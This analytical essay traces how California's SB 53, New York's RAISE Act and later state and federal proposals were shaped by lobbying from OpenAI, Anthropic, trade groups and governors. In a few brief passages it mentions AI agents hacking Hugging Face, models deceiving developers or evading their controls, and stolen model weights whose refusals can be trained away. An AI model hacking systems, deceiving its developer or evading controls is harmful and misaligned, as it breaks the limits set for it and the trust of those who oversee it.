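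The July text of California's bill required developers to report thefts of model weights that could lead to safety risks. The final text requires a report only if the theft causes death or injury. New York later copied this change.

Other amendments removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the law's scope by regulation. Instead, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The law also bars cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk and excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

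At least one change made the bill stricter. The earlier text defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and Bauer-Kahan asked Wiener at a hearing where he got that number. The September text lowered the threshold to 50. "We had to pick a number," Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press.

Mebust said the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The governor's office was newly involved, since Wiener says it had raised none of its criticisms of SB 1047 in time. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his office did not release records of who had asked for which changes.

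The most specific insider account comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. Gandhi told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the bad publicity and economic harm that could result if too many people qualified as whistleblowers. Gandhi took the companies' worry about trade secrets seriously and called the result a balance. A sponsor would have more reason to play down such concessions than to invent them, so the account is fairly good evidence that company pressure shaped the whistleblower clause. No comparable account exists for the removal of the audits.

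### What the companies wanted from SB 53

Anthropic was the only large developer to support the bill publicly. It hired a Sacramento lobbying firm and, according to San Francisco Public Press (2026), spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill. Mebust said the company gave "technical assistance". In its letter of support, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", and wrote that it would prefer federal regulation.

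OpenAI asked for a way to comply without following California's rules directly. On August 11, 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom rather than to the bill's author (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, or had signed the European Union's AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI had already done.

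OpenAI's proposal would have let a company meet its duties through a voluntary agreement that California had no part in writing and might have struggled to enforce. Legislators adopted only a small part of it. California may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, but only if the federal rule is at least as strict.

Google took no public position. Meta set up a super PAC to resist state regulation. The trade associations opposed the bill, but they did not all want the same changes:

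- Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said that planning for hypothetical misuse would burden start-ups. It also warned that detailed public reports could help both competitors and attackers, according to the Senate's floor analysis.
- The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet objected to limiting the main duties to large companies, since a small company can also build a dangerous model. They wanted the law to state that a developer has no duties for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified.
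- The same three groups complained about having to justify redactions and send the state a summary of internal risk assessments every three months. Both requirements stayed in the law.

The experts' report supported the objection about company size. It warned that rules based on a developer's size could miss companies such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI, meanwhile, was urging the state to spare smaller developers. The industry was therefore lobbying in both directions, and Wiener could not have satisfied everyone.

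The value of the concessions depends on what Newsom would have done without them. He had vetoed a bill with audits a year earlier, and another veto would have left California with no law. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor, defended the result as "evidence-generating policy", meaning that disclosures now would help legislators write better rules later. This is a reasonable defence of the published safety plans, but it works less well for incident reports, because the September changes reduced the evidence available about near misses.

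### RAISE before it reached Hochul

New York Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores has a master's degree in machine learning and used to work for the data company Palantir. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said the bill was a response to companies that had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House. Some had released models without publishing safety information.

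Bores recalled sending the leading AI companies a draft in about October 2024 and a second in December, before introducing the bill. Bores said some groups gave "very substantive engagement", but venture capital groups in California declined to exchange marked-up drafts and later spent heavily to kill the bill. Those groups may have seen no point in improving a bill they opposed in principle, and Bores was not a neutral witness. But the account suggests that the fiercest opposition came from outside the companies the bill would have regulated.

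The bill had already shrunk by the time it passed. Bores had announced four aims: a safety plan, a third-party review of the plan, protection for employees who flag risks, and disclosure of serious incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that earlier amendments had removed the third-party review and the employee protections, so Hochul was not responsible for the lack of audits in New York's law. Bores's office said that New York labour law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

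The remaining text was still stricter than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version that both houses passed in June, prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also let state officials see the safety plan with almost no redactions. Legislators received 79 letters about the bill, 73 of them in support, and a poll found that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported it.

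### How a chapter amendment gives lobbyists more time

In most states a governor has days or weeks to act on a bill. New York's customs can stretch this to more than half a year, as MultiState explained shortly after the vote on RAISE:

1. Both houses pass the bill. The governor has 10 days to act, not counting Sundays, or 30 days if the legislature is out of session. But the clock starts only when the legislature delivers the bill, and the state constitution sets no date for that.
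2. Legislators traditionally wait for the governor to ask for the bill. In 2023 they passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June, and Hochul waited until December 22 to request it and veto it.
3. The governor's staff send the sponsors a redline. The two sides negotiate in private, and the sponsors know that the governor can veto the bill if they refuse.
4. The governor signs the original bill in return for a promise that legislators will pass a second one changing it.
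5. Legislators introduce the second bill, the chapter amendment, in the new year. Both houses vote on it and the governor signs it. No law forces them to keep the promise, but no legislature has yet broken one.

Hochul has used this procedure more than any of her predecessors, on about one in seven of the bills that reach her.

RAISE passed on June 12, 2025, and Hochul sent her redline on December 9. That gave lobbyists almost six months to persuade one governor and her staff, rather than a majority in two chambers. Supporters had the same amount of time, but the procedure helps opponents more, because changes to the passed bill can only weaken it unless the governor wants it to be stricter.

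Once Hochul had signed, the sponsors regained some power, but only in theory. If legislators had not passed the agreed amendments, the original RAISE Act would have taken effect on March 19, 2026. Gounardes's communications director, Billy Richling, told San Francisco Public Press that if they missed that date, "we are not doing our jobs correctly". Legislators who broke the deal would probably have found it hard to get another from the same governor.

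### The campaign to influence Hochul

The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, ran the most visible campaign. Transformer found that the network had signed lobbying contracts in New York worth more than $250,000 that year. One, with the firm J Strategies, covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" through petitions, social media and community outreach.

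The group also spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against RAISE, which appeared more than 6 million times from late June to early October. It spent between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook over the summer, partly on advertisements that gave people a form letter to send to the governor. Other advertisements on X warned that overregulation could destroy thousands of technology jobs in New York. These are small sums for a statewide campaign. The Google advertisements cost roughly one cent per view, but nobody has shown that the advertising changed many voters' minds, and the 84 percent figure suggests that opponents still had many voters to persuade.

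NetChoice and the American Innovators Network pressed Hochul to reject RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Chamber of Progress also asked for a veto, arguing that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale". Others asked her to bring the bill closer to SB 53. According to San Francisco Public Press, they included OpenAI and Leading the Future, a super PAC with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The super PAC was also attacking Bores, who had begun a campaign for Congress.

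Gounardes said the lobbying was the most intense since social media companies had fought one of his earlier bills. In January 2026 he told San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the talks, and that Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups had used a "tag-team approach" to disparage RAISE. He joked that their messages had warned the bill would destroy rainbows, cookies and chocolate.

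Both sides also raised money for Hochul, who was running for re-election in 2026. On October 3 Bores co-hosted a fundraiser at a Manhattan restaurant that brought in nearly $250,000. The guests included AI experts and software engineers. Hochul later went to San Francisco to raise money with help from Ron Conway, the investor who had opposed SB 1047, and Julie Samuels, the president of the New York industry group Tech:NYC. Conway also backed Leading the Future.

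David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that unnamed sources had suggested Hochul left the bill on her desk for so long to collect donations from both sides. Hochul's spokeswoman, Kristin Devoe, said, "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions."

### The redline and the final deal

Hochul's redline crossed out all of RAISE and replaced it with the text of SB 53, almost word for word. The journalist Issie Lapowsky first reported this in Transformer in December 2025, relying on two people who had read the document. One of them described the governor's message as "Take it or leave it." Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* confirmed the main points through its own sources.

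The sponsors had ten days to bargain. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the talks stalled at first, with Hochul treating her text as a final offer. She then conceded several points and signed the bill on December 19. The table compares the four texts. Its second column relies on what the reporters' sources said about the redline, and the other columns follow the legislation.

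| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | Hochul's redline, December 2025 | RAISE as finally amended, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as redline | Same as redline |
| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | Not specifically covered | Not specifically covered | Not specifically covered |
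| Release of unsafe models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| What triggers a report | Critical harm, or an incident that is evidence of a higher risk of it | Harm that has already happened | Actual harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Same as final RAISE |
| Deadline for a report | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if someone may die | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
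| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

The first row matters most for companies that build powerful models before they sell much. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's start-up, which had no revenue but was thought to be training large models. MultiState judged that both definitions covered the most advanced developers, which is true of the best-known companies.

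A developer below the revenue threshold that trains a large enough model must still publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. But the penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the chapter amendment, applies only to large frontier developers. A company like Safe Superintelligence could fail to report an incident and face no fine under that clause.

The ban on unsafe releases would have let the state enforce its own standard. Without it, a company can find a serious risk, publish a summary of it and release the model anyway. This would be illegal only if the company's safety plan had promised to hold such a model back.

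The New York bill's sponsors did win some improvements on California's law. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents survived, and it also starts when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Safety plans must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each risk, while California's law requires them to describe only how it "approaches" each one. California's legislators had deleted a similar demand for detail from SB 53. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can add reporting rules, and large developers must pay for it.

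Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said the sponsors had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The New York Law Journal (2025) disagreed, finding that the law did not go substantively further than California's. Gounardes was right on paper, since New York's law is stronger than SB 53 and Illinois had not yet passed its own law, which includes audits. The largest difference from SB 53 is New York's new office, whose value depends on whether it uses its power to write rules.

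The sponsors publicly presented the outcome as a victory over the industry. Their press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), credited them with a "legislative win" despite millions of dollars in lobbying, but did not mention the rewrite they had just accepted, as San Francisco Public Press points out. Gounardes was more candid in January, when he confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and said, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that."

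### What the new trigger does when someone steals a model

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model. The developer finds out the next morning, and nobody has been harmed. The developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as for instructions for making a deadly virus, but Woodside told San Francisco Public Press that anyone with full control of the weights can "train those [refusals] away".

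The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 counted the theft of model weights as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A developer whose weights were stolen would probably have had to tell the attorney general and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours. Officials could then have warned other agencies while the thieves were still working on the model.

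Under the final text of New York's law and under California's SB 53, developers must report the theft of a model only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If the thieves spend eight months removing the safeguards and then help someone carry out an attack, the developer's duty to report begins only after the first injury. The sponsors kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, but it would not apply during those eight months.

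Richling said that Gounardes had noticed this loophole in California's bill and written the original provision to close it. Under that provision, a company could still have argued that a particular theft did not increase the risk of critical harm, so the duty was not quite unconditional, although San Francisco Public Press describes it that way. That argument would have been hard to make if criminals had a complete copy of a leading model.

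There is a case for a narrower trigger that defines minor incidents more carefully, but it doesn't explain why the theft of a frontier model should go unreported until someone is hurt. RAISE also listed "unauthorized use" of a model and a model acting other than at a user's request, and companies see minor versions of both all the time. A developer would have had to decide within three days which of them showed an increased risk of mass casualties. The California trade associations had complained that even 15 days might be too short to establish the facts.

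Under its narrower trigger, SB 53 did not require a report when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026. The June 2025 version of RAISE probably would have, since it covered both autonomous behaviour and the failure of technical controls, as long as the incident was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California legislators to strengthen SB 53 by adding monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Goryachev (2026).

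### Why did Hochul choose California's text?

One of Lapowsky's sources said of Hochul, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." The timing fits, because the super PAC, Leading the Future, released its first advertisement against Bores in the same week as the redline, months before the primary. It had more than $100 million to spend and could also have hurt Hochul in her own race. But the source was guessing at her state of mind, and the people who described the redline to Lapowsky were unhappy with it. Nobody has produced a threat, a message or an aide's testimony. Hochul also refused the most hostile groups' request for a veto.

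The fundraisers explain even less of the outcome. Supporters of RAISE raised a large sum for Hochul and still lost on most of the disputed points, so donations alone did not decide it. New York governors often leave controversial bills until December, though Dayen's sources may be right that Hochul delayed to raise money. Donors on both sides did get to make their case to her in person, unlike most people who wrote letters.

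Devoe said that Hochul judges all legislation "based on the merits". There were real arguments for changing the bill, such as the difficulty of predicting what a court would call an "unreasonable" risk. In her signing memo, Hochul asked for "certain clarifications" about which dangers companies must report. But cutting the maximum fine by 90 percent is not a clarification, and her office declined to discuss the details of the redline. Without a defence of the individual deletions, it is hard to believe that she weighed each one on its merits.

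The best-supported explanation is that Hochul wanted New York's law to be consistent with California's. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that industry lobbyists had argued for matching state laws so that companies would know what to expect. Hochul used similar language when she signed, saying that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. This is the closest she came to giving a public reason. She may also have had federal policy in mind, since Trump was about to sign his order against burdensome state AI laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer argue that the match between the two states weakens the case for federal preemption, because developers don't face conflicting rules. Both wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, whose president had helped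 lead Newsom's expert group, so they may have been sympathetic to California's model.

Consistency would also explain why, according to Lapowsky's sources, the redline went further than Tech:NYC had sought. The group had told legislators that it preferred some of RAISE's wording to SB 53's, but Hochul's text didn't reflect those preferences. The two sides were not far apart, since a Tech:NYC representative had separately told The New York Times that the group wanted RAISE to look more like SB 53. But if Hochul had been working from the group's requests, she would presumably have kept the wording it liked. She seems instead to have worked from a law that another Democratic governor had already signed and that the industry could accept.

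New York could have included stricter provisions, such as higher fines, without conflicting with California's law, because a company can obey both laws by following the stricter one. Hochul also accepted a different reporting deadline in the final deal, so she did not need the laws to be identical. She most likely wanted a law she could sign without a long fight with the industry, and SB 53 was the obvious candidate. If so, much of the lobbying that shaped New York's law took place in Sacramento three months earlier. According to San Francisco Public Press, the change that exempted most thefts of model weights required copying only 12 lines from California's law.

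## How do companies decide what to say about a safety bill?

A company's letter on a safety bill presents a single view, though its staff may disagree. Researchers may want the bill to pass while policy staff try to weaken it, and executives must also consider investors, competitors and what the governor is likely to sign. Former OpenAI employees have described these arguments to reporters, mostly anonymously. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave his own account in a long public post in December 2026. Google, Meta and Microsoft have disclosed much less, and outsiders know their positions mainly from letters, lobbyists and trade associations.

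### OpenAI before and after Chris Lehane

Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official and Meta executive, ran OpenAI's policy work until 2024. After the release of ChatGPT, she led the company's efforts to explain the technology to policymakers. She sat behind Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at a Senate hearing in May 2023 when he proposed requiring companies that develop large language models to have a licence. *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky's profile of Makanju's successor, Chris Lehane, draws on interviews with 18 people. One of them, a former Biden administration official, called Makanju "a straight shooter".

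Lehane had worked in Bill Clinton's White House, helped Airbnb resist local housing rules and set up Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, Lehane advised him as a consultant. He joined the company in early 2024 and had taken charge of global policy by August. A former employee told Lapowsky that OpenAI moved Makanju to a less prominent job against her wishes. OpenAI declined to comment on personnel.

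Makanju and Lehane had different styles. A former Obama official said Makanju wanted OpenAI to "be seen as a constructive player". A friend and former colleague of Lehane's said he never tailors his message to what people want to hear, and would rather say outright that regulation is stupid and bad for America. The friend also said Lehane takes on a fight only after deciding that it matters to him and fits his values.

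Lehane's arrival doesn't fully explain OpenAI's change of tone, because other companies changed theirs too. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) observed that the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China. President Trump had taken office two months earlier, and a company that still wanted licensing would have found little support in his White House.

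### Employees who disagreed

Some long-serving OpenAI staff thought SB 1047 was fairly light and were surprised when the company opposed it, according to the former employee. In early September 2024, a group of them signed an open letter to Governor Newsom supporting the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief of strategy, sent staff a note encouraging them to sign if they wanted to.

Kwon's note allowed employees to disagree with OpenAI's position in public. This counts in the company's favour, since a company lobbying against a bill has an obvious reason to discourage its employees from endorsing it. But OpenAI had already announced its opposition in August, so the decision was final by then, and nothing suggests that employees had much say in it. The former employee blamed a policy team that had become "just like a bulldog, attacking bills that people actually supported".

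OpenAI told Lapowsky that it had opposed SB 1047 before Lehane officially took the policy job. This makes it less likely that he alone made the decision, but he could still have influenced it, because he had worked at the company for months by then and his responsibilities were growing. Lapowsky also cites reports that OpenAI suspended plans to expand its San Francisco offices while it pressed Newsom for a veto. The company declined to comment on those plans.

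Several researchers left OpenAI and complained about limits on what they could publish. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, wrote in October 2024 that the constraints "have become too much". Tom Cunningham, who worked on economic research, warned in a farewell message that his team was turning into an advocacy arm for the company. An anonymous former employee said that Lehane's growing influence was part of why some safety-focused colleagues left, but this is one person's judgement of other people's motives.

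Legislators depend on AI companies for much of what they know about the technology's risks and its effects on jobs, so a company that withheld unwelcome findings would influence bills before anyone had drafted them. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, denied that the company ignores its researchers and said it relies on their technical input when forming its positions. She also defended the economic team's work as rigorous and credited Lehane with pushing to hire Aaron Chatterji, a former chief economist of the Commerce Department.

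### Amodei's account of Anthropic

Amodei wrote his post in reply to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, Bullock had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety legislation, but people now had to judge the company by its actions. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) printed Amodei's full reply in Chinese translation.

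Amodei says Anthropic judged early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and that all the large companies hated the bill far more than most legislation. He did not count Anthropic, which had about 500 employees, as large. So for several weeks he spent hours a day on a compromise. He read the bill repeatedly, asked other companies what worried them, and studied sceptics of regulation and the economic theory of regulatory capture. He then drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its author's team, and wrote most of the letter in which Anthropic proposed its amendments.

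Anthropic next tried to persuade the other companies to soften their opposition. Amodei thinks this nearly worked, but the companies decided the amended bill was still too strict, and Anthropic would not concede more. Anthropic then sent Newsom its cautious letter of support, and Amodei called the governor to repeat the message.

Amodei's account makes sense of a letter that seemed oddly hesitant in 2024, but Amodei is telling it in hindsight. A Microsoft lobbyist described the company as officially neutral at the time, and Newsom still vetoed the bill. One large company's neutrality may have been necessary, as Amodei believed, but it was not enough for the bill to become law.

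Another explanation for the hesitation is that Anthropic was caught between Amazon, one of its main investors, and employees who wanted to support SB 1047. Amodei's post doesn't mention Amazon, but he writes that an investor made an extreme threat, which he compares to the Mafia's methods, to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. He doesn't name the investor or say whether this person had a stake in Anthropic. The post is therefore evidence of investor pressure on the company, but the claim about Amazon remains unproven.

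Amodei also says that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to SB 53, and that the bill's author then made compromises so that at least one other large AI company would not oppose it. He does not identify the company or the compromises. But together with Sunny Gandhi's account of the whistleblower clause, this makes it more likely that the late cuts came from companies as well as the governor's office.

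### OpenAI's positions since 2023

OpenAI's requests to governments have changed often enough to be easier to follow in a table.

| Date | What OpenAI supported or opposed | What this meant for the company |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Proposed licences for developers of large language models | It would have needed federal permission to operate |
| August 2024 | Opposed SB 1047 | No new duties in California |
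| March 2025 | Asked the White House to override state AI laws | Freedom from state rules, with voluntary federal testing |
| August 2025 | Asked Newsom to accept federal or European agreements as compliance | One set of commitments instead of several |
| April 2026 | Backed Illinois SB 3444 | Protection from liability for catastrophes |
| May 2026 | Endorsed Illinois SB 315 and promoted "reverse federalism" | Similar duties in three large states, plus yearly audits in one |
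| June 2026 | Proposed a federal standard overriding state rules | National duties in place of state ones |
| September 2026 | Called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills | More outside scrutiny, and new duties for chatbots used by children |

OpenAI has consistently preferred federal rules to state ones, but it has changed how it deals with the states while Congress fails to act. In 2024 and early 2025 it tried to stop them from regulating frontier models, and by 2026 it was helping to choose the text of their legislation.

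### "Reverse federalism"

Lehane calls the newer approach "reverse federalism". If a few large states pass similar laws, those laws become a national standard without a vote in Congress, because a developer that sells everywhere will usually build one compliance system around them. Congress can then adopt the shared text. In May 2026, he told Politico that he wanted big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard" (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*).

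He said OpenAI had stopped resisting because California, New York and Illinois were Democratic states that were going to regulate AI anyway, so the remaining question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. He described governors as "incredibly important", because a bill ends up on their desks however many legislators have worked on it, and said that Newsom and Hochul worried about losing the economic benefits of AI. Negotiations with the governor did heavily shape the final texts of the California and New York laws. Newsom's spokeswoman, Tara Gallegos, objected that the governor's decisions "are not engineered by any one stakeholder".

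Lehane's model was data privacy law. After Congress failed to pass a privacy law, technology lobbyists persuaded many states to pass nearly identical ones. Privacy advocates considered these laws a gift to the industry, partly because people couldn't sue over violations. Lehane said the AI laws were different because OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules that would give the public confidence in the technology. Politico judged that the AI laws would give OpenAI a stable legal framework with few penalties and little new liability.

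The Revolving Door Project, a group that investigates corporate influence on government, calls the strategy a backup for the period when the Trump administration was struggling to get Congress to override state laws. OpenAI's next proposal, a June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation, supports this reading. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint specified preemption of state laws much more fully than the methods for measuring risk, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress had enacted preemption first, state duties might have disappeared before the federal ones worked.

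OpenAI has hired people who can carry the strategy into more states. Ann O'Leary, Newsom's former chief of staff, became its vice president of global policy. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reports that Jessica Schumer, who is Senator Chuck Schumer's daughter and was chief of staff to an Obama administration economist, will run policy in the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House, will cover the Southeast. Politico had noticed that Lehane's career gave him many more connections among Democrats than among Republicans, and hiring Harvill-Childs addresses that weakness.

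### Anthropic's push for stricter state laws

Anthropic wants each state to go further than the one before. Its head of state and local policy, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that the 2025 transparency laws were an important start, but "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic pushes states to compete on ever-tougher AI safety rules* (2026), which summarises another Politico report, describes the company as backing progressively stricter bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. Amodei says Anthropic also promoted bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana.

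In July, Lehane (2026) set out the objection to this approach in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He warned of "policy creep", in which every state adds requirements until regulators struggle to enforce them and companies spend money on paperwork that they could have spent on safety. He also argued that states lack the classified information and technical staff to review the most dangerous models.

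The argument that states lack technical capacity is stronger than the argument that their laws multiply a developer's costs. When each law is stricter than the last, a developer can usually just follow the strictest, as with California and New York. But a state agency without security clearances could not properly judge whether a model helps people make biological weapons, however well the law was drafted.

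### Illinois and its audits

Illinois was the first state where the two companies applied their strategies to a bill stronger than the existing laws, and they began on opposite sides. Munis (2026) reported in Fortune in April that OpenAI was backing SB 3444, which dealt with liability when AI causes a disaster, while Anthropic supported a competing bill. SB 3444 would have shielded developers from liability, according to Gizmodo, and Anthropic was working privately to change or kill it. Fernandez said that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

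A month later both companies supported a different bill, SB 315, which required yearly outside audits. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that the legislature passed it in May and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July.

OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill surprised Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had fought the company over SB 1047 and SB 53 and received one of its subpoenas. Calvin told Politico that he would have expected OpenAI to ask Illinois for the same law as California and New York, "without audits". He called its earlier state lobbying "extremely reactive and haphazard", and thought Illinois looked like a deliberate reset after the company perhaps realised some of its methods were not working. Because Calvin had reason to distrust OpenAI, his praise is more credible than a supporter's would be.

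The endorsement still fits Lehane's strategy. Terms.Law (2026) points out that wanting matching laws and wanting ever-stricter laws can lead to the same position on a particular bill. Illinois kept most of the shared text and added one large requirement. By July Lehane was listing independent audits among the core elements that other states should copy, so the standard OpenAI wanted everyone to match had become stricter. Anthropic can reasonably claim some credit for that. Amodei says the company played a key role in the Illinois law, though nobody outside it has described that role in as much detail.

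The companies' strategies are easier to tell apart in Massachusetts. A proposal in the state Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models' catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and safety groups support the language, part of a larger economic development bill, while OpenAI and Google oppose it.

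OpenAI has also said that it supports "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation. The two positions are compatible because auditors and evaluators do different work. An Illinois-style auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and its own safety plan. An evaluator studies the model and forms a separate opinion of how dangerous it is, which could contradict the developer's. OpenAI says it would rather have the federal government require these assessments, because it can set consistent standards for evaluators' qualifications and security. That is a serious reason, but OpenAI still accepted the milder form of outside scrutiny and resisted the one more likely to delay a release.

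### The September endorsements

In September Lehane's tone changed. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules and wrote that aligning state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". He announced OpenAI's support for four California bills:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks.
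- AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.
- SB 1119 would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits for companion chatbots that children use.
- AB 1864 would make companies that manufacture DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences.

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills earlier and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. This was a real change of position, but it came after all four bills had passed the legislature, so the company's support could at most help persuade Newsom to sign them. AB 1864 places duties on DNA manufacturers, and AB 1405 on auditors.

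The timing also makes OpenAI's motive hard to determine. Its agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, its newest model was far more capable, and legislators were under growing pressure to act. Either increased worry or a desire to repair its reputation would have given OpenAI good reason to endorse the bills that month.

### Amodei's proposals and the leaked draft

Anthropic began asking for binding federal rules in June 2026. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving too quickly for lawmakers. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

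Anthropic published the details as its Advanced AI Framework. Large developers would release a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder. They would also hire at least one independent evaluator. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient one, Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers. The government could block risky models, and fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz. Congress would override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was more confident about some parts of the framework than others.

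Amodei says Anthropic was the first large AI company to support mandatory testing with a real power to block releases, and that nobody pressed it to do so. The claim to be first needs qualifying, because Altman's 2023 licensing proposal would presumably have let the government refuse a licence. But Altman has since backed away from that idea, and Anthropic's framework was far more detailed.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the main provisions of a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's SB 53, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their evaluators as long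 as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that a few congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as legislation. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his defence at length. Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds taken from California law. He wanted the Commerce Department to get a federal court's permission before blocking a model, because such a large power could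 be abused. He also promised to revise the preemption section so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, thought a court hearing would come too late. He argued that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and defend its decision in court afterwards, since some AI disasters could not be undone. He also noted that the evaluator the developer chose would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company.

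In December, Amodei defended the general idea of court review. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block releases never has to explain itself, so it may become careless and approve too much. An agency that must persuade a judge, he said, will prepare its cases properly and may be stricter in practice. This is plausible for routine approvals, although he gives no example of an industry where it has happened. His argument doesn't address Mowshowitz's concern about emergencies, when speed matters more than a well-prepared case. A law could allow a short emergency halt followed by a prompt hearing.

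Amodei also admitted that the preemption language was too broad and that his team should not have made the text look like a complete bill. He had not read it, because he didn't regard it as a serious attempt to pass legislation. Anthropic's spokesperson had sounded more committed in October, saying the bill represented the framework's proposals and Congress should act on them. Both statements may be sincere, but a congressional aide who received the draft could not have known that the chief executive had never read it.

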